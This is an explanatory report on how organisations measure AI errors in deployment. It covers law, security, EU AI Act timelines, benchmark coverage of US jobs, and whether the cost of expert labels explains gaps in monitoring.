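Independent researchers sometimes test legal tools. In 2024, a Stanford-led team put about 200 questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that the tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time, with a margin of error of 5 to 7 points. This was a useful warning to buyers, who would have had to spend more to measure this themselves. But the tools have changed since, and a firm cannot tell from a fixed set of questions how a tool performs on its own cases.

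### Security

Security teams check AI systems in two main ways. Analysts review alerts, and testers attack the organisation's own systems to see whether the software detects the attack.

Analysts usually see the alerts that the AI flags as serious, so they learn about its false alarms. To find intrusions it missed, they would have to review some of the alerts it labeled harmless. Suppose a system dismisses 10,000 alerts a day and 1 in 100,000 is a real intrusion. An analyst who reviewed 80 random dismissed alerts a day would find one intrusion every 1,250 days on average, or about every 3.4 years.

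Planted attacks give much quicker answers because the testers know when and how they attacked, so they can tell whether the system caught each attack without asking an expert to judge every alert. If a system catches 90% of planted attacks, a test with 20 attacks measures this rate to within about 13 percentage points, and a test with 139 measures it to within 5. The attacks need to differ from each other, because 139 copies of one attack would mostly show how the system handles that attack.

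Since January 2025, EU law has required the most important financial firms to undergo realistic attacks on their live systems at least once every three years. These exercises test staff and procedures as well as software, and a malware detector can lose much of its accuracy within a year, long before the next test may be due. Testers can also only use methods they know about, so a security team may have a good estimate of how often its AI misses known attacks but little idea how many new ones it misses.

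### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, but its definition includes only some of the AI that professionals use.

| System | High-risk under the Act? | When the main duties start |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices that need outside assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Credit scoring of individuals | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Tools that help judges research and apply the law | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
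| Detection of financial fraud | Generally no | None |
| Law firms' contract and research tools | Generally no | None |
| Detection of cyberattacks | Generally no | None |

The dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in the European Union in July 2026. The main duties for credit scoring and court tools would otherwise have started in August 2026. The EU postponed them partly because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules.

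Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* nevertheless lists the Act's monitoring duties as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in products such as medical devices. These duties require a provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and to report serious incidents. The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains these duties, but it did postpone the part containing the article that defines which systems are high-risk. A provider could therefore argue that the monitoring duties do not yet apply to any system, and the text does not clearly settle the question.

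Older systems may avoid the duties for much longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start must comply only if their makers substantially modify them, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption depends on whether the system's design has changed, but an unchanged system can still make more errors if its cases change. A hospital could therefore go on for years buying a model designed in 2027 while its patients became less like those in the original tests.

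The Omnibus also removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This lets providers adapt their plans to their own products but may make the plans harder to compare. The template could still help if the Commission used it to ask providers how large a rise in errors they would detect, how quickly, and with how many labels.

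### What benchmarks cover

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* measures how well public tests of AI cover American jobs. Mercor used 29 benchmarks and a government list of 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. An AI model matched each benchmark question, or prompt, to the tasks it resembled. A task counts as covered if it matches at least five prompts, and an occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is.

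| Job family | Occupations with a covered task | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Law | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |
| All occupations | 208 of 923 | 23% |

Only 924 tasks qualified, or about 5% of the total. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Coverage rises with an occupation's total wages (the average wage times the number of workers). For example, the benchmarks cover lawyers' work heavily but barely cover that of legal secretaries and court clerks, even though AI could affect their tasks to a similar degree.

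The low figure for healthcare is partly due to how Mercor chose its benchmarks. It included only those in which an AI carries out a task, not those in which it answers questions or gives advice. This seems to rule out HealthBench and many other medical tests. Many of the 89 healthcare occupations also involve physical work, such as surgery and cleaning teeth, which a test on a computer cannot measure well.

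Mercor says its results are provisional because its list of benchmarks is incomplete. It also left out benchmarks that leading models have nearly solved and limited how many it included for each job family. It checked the AI model's matching against experts only on its own benchmarks. Mercor sells expert work to AI companies, so it would benefit if they paid to fill the gaps.

Even good benchmark coverage would not be monitoring, because benchmarks use fixed questions instead of the cases a system handles in use. Five prompts are also a very small sample. A system that passed all five could still fail on as many as 45% of such prompts, at 95% confidence. Medicine has much lower benchmark coverage than law, but there is more evidence that hospitals check their AI in use than that law firms do.

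### Do label costs explain the gaps?

The hospital survey and Mercor's map both suggest that scale matters, but neither shows that expert labels are the main obstacle. Independent hospitals monitor less even though many of the labels for their predictive models come from events rather than experts. They may lack analysts. A hospital that can build a model probably has people who can monitor one, and Chang and colleagues report that among hospitals using predictive AI, 55% of those in a system have built some of their own models, compared with 23% of independent ones.

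Mercor's map is evidence that a high price per label does not by itself stop people from collecting labels. Benchmarks cover lawyers' work better than legal secretaries' work, even though lawyers charge much more. AI companies seem willing to pay for expensive labels if the market is large enough, but a small hospital has no such market over which to spread the cost.

Legal duties clearly make a difference in mortgage lending, where lenders that sell loans to Fannie Mae must sample them at random. But the duty has to include measurement. Lawyers' strict duty to check their work, for example, produces no error rates. Making someone responsible may not be enough either. In the hospital survey, only 3% of hospitals chose "none of the above" when asked who was accountable for evaluating models, yet 42% did not report monitoring all or most of their models.

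The EU's new dates could help researchers separate the effect of legal duties on monitoring from the effect of label costs. From December 2027, a bank will have to meet the high-risk rules for new credit-scoring systems but generally not for fraud detection. Researchers could compare how much the same banks spend on monitoring each kind of system before and after that date. If spending grew only for credit scoring, label costs could hardly explain the difference. In the United States, researchers could check whether large banks have cut back on monitoring since regulators replaced the 2011 guidance.

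Organisations may also monitor errors more closely when the errors hurt them. The bank or the merchant usually bears the loss from a missed fraud, while the customer bears much of the inconvenience when the bank blocks an honest payment. Banks know far more about the frauds they missed than about the honest payments they blocked. This may be because missed frauds hurt banks more, or because missed frauds come to light on their own, and the comparison cannot show which.

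The hospital evidence has the same problem. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that used AI to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to test it locally than those that used it for outpatient follow-up. This may be because errors about inpatients can do serious harm, or because hospitals find out sooner what happened to those patients.

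Security is a counterexample. A company that suffers an intrusion bears much of the harm, and an analyst can often judge an alert in minutes, yet companies know little about the intrusions their systems dismiss. The main obstacle seems to be that intrusions are rare and later events seldom reveal the dismissed ones. The rarity of intrusions also makes looking for them more expensive.

Liability can either encourage or discourage organisations from measuring AI errors. A hospital that could lose a lawsuit over an AI error has a reason to find such errors early. But if it measures a high error rate and keeps using the system, a patient's lawyer may later use the records against it. Some organisations may therefore prefer not to measure. Researchers could test this by comparing places where the law protects internal quality reviews from use in court with places where it does not.

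Access to data matters most when the user and the vendor are different organisations. The vendor is large enough to pay for labels but may not be allowed to see the cases, while the hospital or law firm that holds them is too small to pay for labelling. If access to data were the main obstacle to monitoring, organisations that built their own systems would monitor them much better than similar organisations that bought them. The published hospital figures do not include that comparison.

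A trial could test whether the cost of labels keeps hospitals from monitoring their AI. A regulator or charity could offer free expert labels to a random half of the independent hospitals that use AI to read scans or write notes, then compare how many in each half monitored it. If free labels raised the share of hospitals that monitored their AI from 38% to 58%, about 94 hospitals in each half would be enough to detect the effect. If the share barely changed, the hospitals probably lacked something else, such as analysts, data or a reason to monitor. Recruitment might be difficult, because only about 170 of the independent hospitals in the 2024 survey used predictive AI.
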